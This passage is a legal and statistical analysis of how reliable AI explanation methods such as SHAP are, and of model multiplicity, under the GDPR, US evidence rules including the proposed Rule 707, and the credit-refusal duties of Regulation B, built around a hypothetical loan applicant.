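Their remaining kind of evidence is model multiplicity. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices for which it has no strong reason, such as the random starting point. Thirty accept the applicant and 70 refuse her. If the right decision is to refuse her, 30 of the models are wrong, and if it is to accept her, 70 are wrong. The probability that a model drawn at random from this process decides her case wrongly is therefore at least the smaller of the two shares:

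$$P(\text{wrong})\ \ge\ \min\{P(\text{accept}),\,P(\text{refuse})\}$$

This result assumes that her recorded data are correct. The process has at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong before anyone knows which model the lender will use, but that doesn't mean her actual refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusing her is right, all 70 models that refuse her are right. But she can fairly argue that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice, since the lender would have been equally justified in using one of the 30 models that accept her. That seems a strong reason for a person to review her case, but a weaker one for automatically reversing a decision that most of the models support.

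The lender would need many models to report this reliably. If half of all possible models accept someone, the minority in a sample of five models averages only 31%, so a small sample makes the decision look more settled than it is. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the lender to draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, which would prevent it from choosing models that agree.

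The share of models that disagree measures uncertainty about the decision, not the explanation. All 100 models might refuse the applicant for different main reasons, and multiplicity would then give her no ground for a reversal. Confidence in the decision may therefore matter more to someone who wants the loan, but knowing what to change also requires confidence in the explanation.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all these kinds of evidence, but the legal support is uneven. The Court of Justice has confirmed that people may check their personal data, and Article 22 lets them express their point of view, which can reasonably include new evidence. The right to learn about the other 99 models is less certain, because the Court required an explanation of what the lender actually applied, and the lender did not apply those models. Freiesleben and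 colleagues also rely on a passage in the GDPR's introduction about minimising the risk of errors, but such passages guide interpretation and do not create binding duties on their own.

Training and checking many models would also be expensive, and letting applicants try different values could reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision means little without such evidence. If a lender can't afford to provide it, they question whether the lender should automate the decision.

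## Legal analysis in the United States: court evidence and credit refusals

US federal law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions comparable to the rights in Europe, but the reliability of an explanation can still matter in court and in lending. Judges may ask expert witnesses how often their methods go wrong, and lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

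Suppose the loan applicant is American and sues the lender, claiming that its letter gave the wrong reason for refusing her. The lender calls an expert who ran SHAP on its model and will testify that income counted most, as the letter said. A judge has to decide whether the jury may hear the testimony.

### Error rates under Rule 702

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets four requirements for expert testimony. The side that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five things for judges to consider when they assess a scientific method:

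- whether anyone can test it, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

The list is flexible, and the Court set no maximum error rate.

An error rate is easiest to define for a method that gives yes-or-no answers. A laboratory can show fingerprint examiners pairs of prints from known people and count the wrong matches. An attribution, however, is a number, and an estimate of -0.10 will nearly always be slightly off, so the expert must make a claim that is either right or wrong before an error rate can be defined. The table is based on the assumptions that the applicant's four attributions are exact and that SHAP estimates each with an independent standard error of 0.02.

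| Claim | Share of runs that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Income counted against the applicant | Less than one in a million |
| Income and length of employment were the two features that counted most against her | Under 6% |
| Income counted more than length of employment | 36% |

SHAP therefore has no single error rate, even for one applicant. A judge could reasonably allow the first two claims and exclude the third.

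When an expert testifies about one past refusal, the model is fixed, so the expert needs an interval for sampling error. The 5% failure rate implied by a 95% interval is only a *potential* rate of error, because it assumes that the method works as designed. A measured failure rate is closer to a *known* one. Slack and colleagues measured a rate of 10.4% for BayesSHAP on German Credit, so an expert who quoted 5% would have understated the error rate by about half. A conformal interval guarantees its rate only as an average over many applicants, not for the one applicant in the lawsuit.

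With only four features, the expert could calculate exact Shapley values and avoid sampling error. The applicant's lawyer should then ask about the reference group. If the expert testified that the lender's models *generally* rely on income, the court would need to see how the attribution varies across retrained models.

Lawsuits also give one side a reason to mislead. The attack that Tang and colleagues studied makes LIME and SHAP explanations of a biased model look harmless, and in this case the lender built the model. An explanation method's error rate on ordinary models could not be used to estimate its error rate on a model designed to fool it. The applicant's expert would need enough access to test the model on both real applications and the artificial ones that SHAP generates.

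### Matching the explanation to the legal claim

In *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation*, Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell (2022) argue that explanations in court have to fit the specific facts a claimant must prove. They consider claims for misleading conduct, negligence and unsafe products. An accurate attribution may not help the jury if it doesn't address those facts.

A claim for misleading conduct may depend on how a system behaves in general. In 2020, an Australian court found that the hotel website Trivago had misled consumers by suggesting that it would help them find the cheapest rates. Its algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago per click, and in 66.8% of listings the top offer was not the cheapest. For a claim like this, a global explanation and a simple count are more useful than attributions for one search.

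Negligence claims usually involve asking what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian at dusk, and SHAP gives low light the largest attribution in the robot's decision not to stop. That attribution doesn't show that the robot would have stopped in daylight. An expert could test this by running the software on the recorded scene with the brightness raised. The relevant error rate would be how often such reruns wrongly predict what the robot does on a real street, which an interval around the SHAP value could not measure.

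The claimant must also show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. The robot's test records and earlier accidents are better evidence of that than any explanation of one decision. But an attribution can suggest what to investigate, such as whether the manufacturer ever tested the robot at dusk.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, which leaves a gap when someone else presents an AI system's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the perpetrator. No evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony.

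The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. It would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a witness. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments".

Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, counts 59 written public comments by the deadline of 16 February 2026. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the term covers a computer printout. Others found the exemption for simple instruments too vague, or feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to present AI evidence without an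 expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this".

Critics also disagreed about the link to Rule 702. Testimony in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that the committee should write separate standards for machines instead of borrowing the vocabulary of human experts. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, objected that the same AI output would then face one standard when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did.

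The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. At the committee's meeting on 7 May 2026, its representative said that the problem of parties offering AI evidence without experts was still anticipated rather than current, and that judges could already demand an expert under their general power to manage trials. She also worried that the rule would affect technologies that courts routinely use and that combine AI with other software. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that infers the owner's relationships from them, and thought that only the second might need an expert.

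Committee members preferred a redraft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines and drops the exemption for instruments. The side offering the evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to show that the system is reliable. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof. They unanimously agreed to discuss the redraft again in the autumn.

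Under the redraft's explanatory note, courts should usually find that a system has not been shown to be reliable if nobody can explain its results. An expert can overcome that presumption by describing how developers trained the system and establishing a low error rate, for example through validation studies. Judge Richard Sullivan had raised the same difficulty earlier. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes him as saying that a system no witness can explain may still be reliable, but can't go through "the traditional Daubert analysis".

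The note therefore treats a low error rate as a possible substitute for an explanation. That seems sensible for a facial recognition match, because researchers can test the system on thousands of known faces without understanding how it works. But this error rate applies to the system's output, and the note sets no standard for the accuracy of an explanation. If a party used SHAP to persuade a judge that the system had relied on sensible features, the judge would need to know how often such explanations are wrong. Otherwise, a plausible but false explanation could lead the judge to admit the output of an unreliable system.

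The new definition may also leave out explanation methods. It covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", whereas SHAP only calculates how much each feature contributed to an existing prediction. If a loan officer with no technical training presented a SHAP chart from the lender's software, a court might treat the chart as part of the model's output, or decide that Rule 707 didn't apply. The earlier wording would more clearly have covered the chart.

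Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is still only a draft. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), describes the autumn event as a chance to decide whether the AI rules are needed at all.

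### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

An applicant who is refused credit can get the lender's reasons without suing. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

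A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of employment" without adding that the employment was too short.

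None of this requires a margin of error, but a lender that relies on a rough estimate risks naming the wrong factor. The choice of method also matters, because when a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. The conditional Shapley values that gave length of employment as a reason in a model that used only income would fail this test, however precisely the lender calculated them.

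The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex algorithms in two guidance documents. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender can't excuse vague or missing reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand. It added that post hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate their accuracy. In Circular 2023-03, it said that lenders can't simply pick the closest reason from a sample form. If a lender used a model and refused someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an accurate enough reason.

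Such circulars interpret the law and don't create new duties. The Bureau can withdraw them easily, as it did with 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should first check that it is still in force. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain without the circulars, but a lender would have more room to argue about how thoroughly it must validate an explanation method.

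### Two permitted comparisons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. The commentary also allows other methods that give substantially similar results.

The two comparisons use different reference groups. In a simple points system, where each factor adds its own points to the score, the first comparison gives exactly the marginal Shapley values with all applicants as the reference. A complex model has no separate points for each factor, so Shapley values are a natural way to extend the comparison to such models, although the commentary doesn't mention them.

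The two comparisons can lead to different letters. Compared with all applicants, who average 0.60, her income has the largest attribution, at -0.10. Suppose people who only just pass average 0.51, and many of them also have modest incomes. Compared with this group, the attributions might be -0.03 for income, -0.06 for length of employment, -0.02 for debt and +0.02 for account age. These also lead to her score of 0.42, but length of employment is now the main reason. Both calculations could be exact, and the commentary permits both comparisons.

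The second comparison seems more useful to an applicant who wants to be accepted next time, because it shows how she differs from people who were accepted. Whichever comparison the lender chooses, it should use the same one for everyone, because otherwise it could pick the more convenient reason for each letter.

### When the cut-off falls between two close reasons

If the lender compares the applicant with all applicants and wants to give only one reason, it must choose between income and length of employment, whose intervals overlap too much to rank reliably. Even if income really is slightly ahead, length of employment contributed -0.09, which is hard to dismiss as minor, so a letter that names only income probably leaves out a principal reason.

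The lender can name both reasons, because Regulation B doesn't require it to rank them or to stop at one. It should be more careful about listing debt as a third reason. At -0.04, debt counted less than half as much as either of the others, and an applicant who saw all three in an unranked list might decide to pay off her debts first.

The order can matter under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the lender refused her partly because of a credit score drawn from her credit report, the Act generally requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. A ranking test would then bear directly on whether the list is accurate.

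Larger models make the cut-off harder to avoid. Suppose another lender's model has 30 features, and the fourth and fifth largest attributions against an applicant are -0.031 and -0.029, each with an independent standard error of 0.004. If nothing else is known about the two features, there is about a 36% chance that the fifth should have been fourth, but only about a 2% chance that the omitted feature counted more than the named one by over 0.01. The lender could sensibly treat small reversals as harmless and concentrate on preventing large ones.

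### Whether to tell the applicant

The case for disclosing uncertainty is strongest when disclosure could change what the applicant does. If the lender told her that income and length of employment counted about equally, she would have reason not to change jobs just to earn more. This would also be more accurate than implying that the lender knows which factor ranked first, and it would give her grounds to ask for a second calculation if she disputes the letter.

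The argument against the warning is that applicants may misunderstand it, as some people in the winery study misread the margins. The study is evidence against printing "-0.10, plus or minus 0.04", but much weaker evidence against an ordinary sentence that names both reasons.

Lenders could also use disclosure of uncertainty to justify vague refusal letters. A lender might write that "several factors may have contributed, and their importance is uncertain", which would tell the applicant almost nothing. It could even create the uncertainty by running SHAP with too few samples, and choosing not to pay for more computing is a poor reason for a vague letter. If two features are still tied after a reasonable number of runs, the letter can name both and still be specific.

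The third option is to leave the uncertainty out of the letter and use it in internal checks. Before sending a refusal, the lender's software would test whether any omitted feature might have counted substantially more than a named one. If so, it would draw more samples, and if the doubt remained, it would add the omitted feature to the list. The applicant would get a short letter with better reasons. This seems the best default for sampling error, because most applicants need the correct reasons more than the statistics behind them.

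Applicants can't see whether a lender has carried out internal checks. Regulation B already requires most lenders to keep applications and refusal notices for 25 months, and they could store the standard errors, the reference group and the software settings in the same file. A regulator could then rerun a sample of the explanations and count how often the notices left out a principal reason.

These records might also help the lender defend itself. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent mistakes in refusal notices, including calculation errors, if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid them and corrects a mistake once it finds one. It is uncertain whether a bad sampling run would count, because sampling error is a known property of the method rather than a malfunction. But a lender that had never measured the error would struggle to show that it had tried to avoid it.
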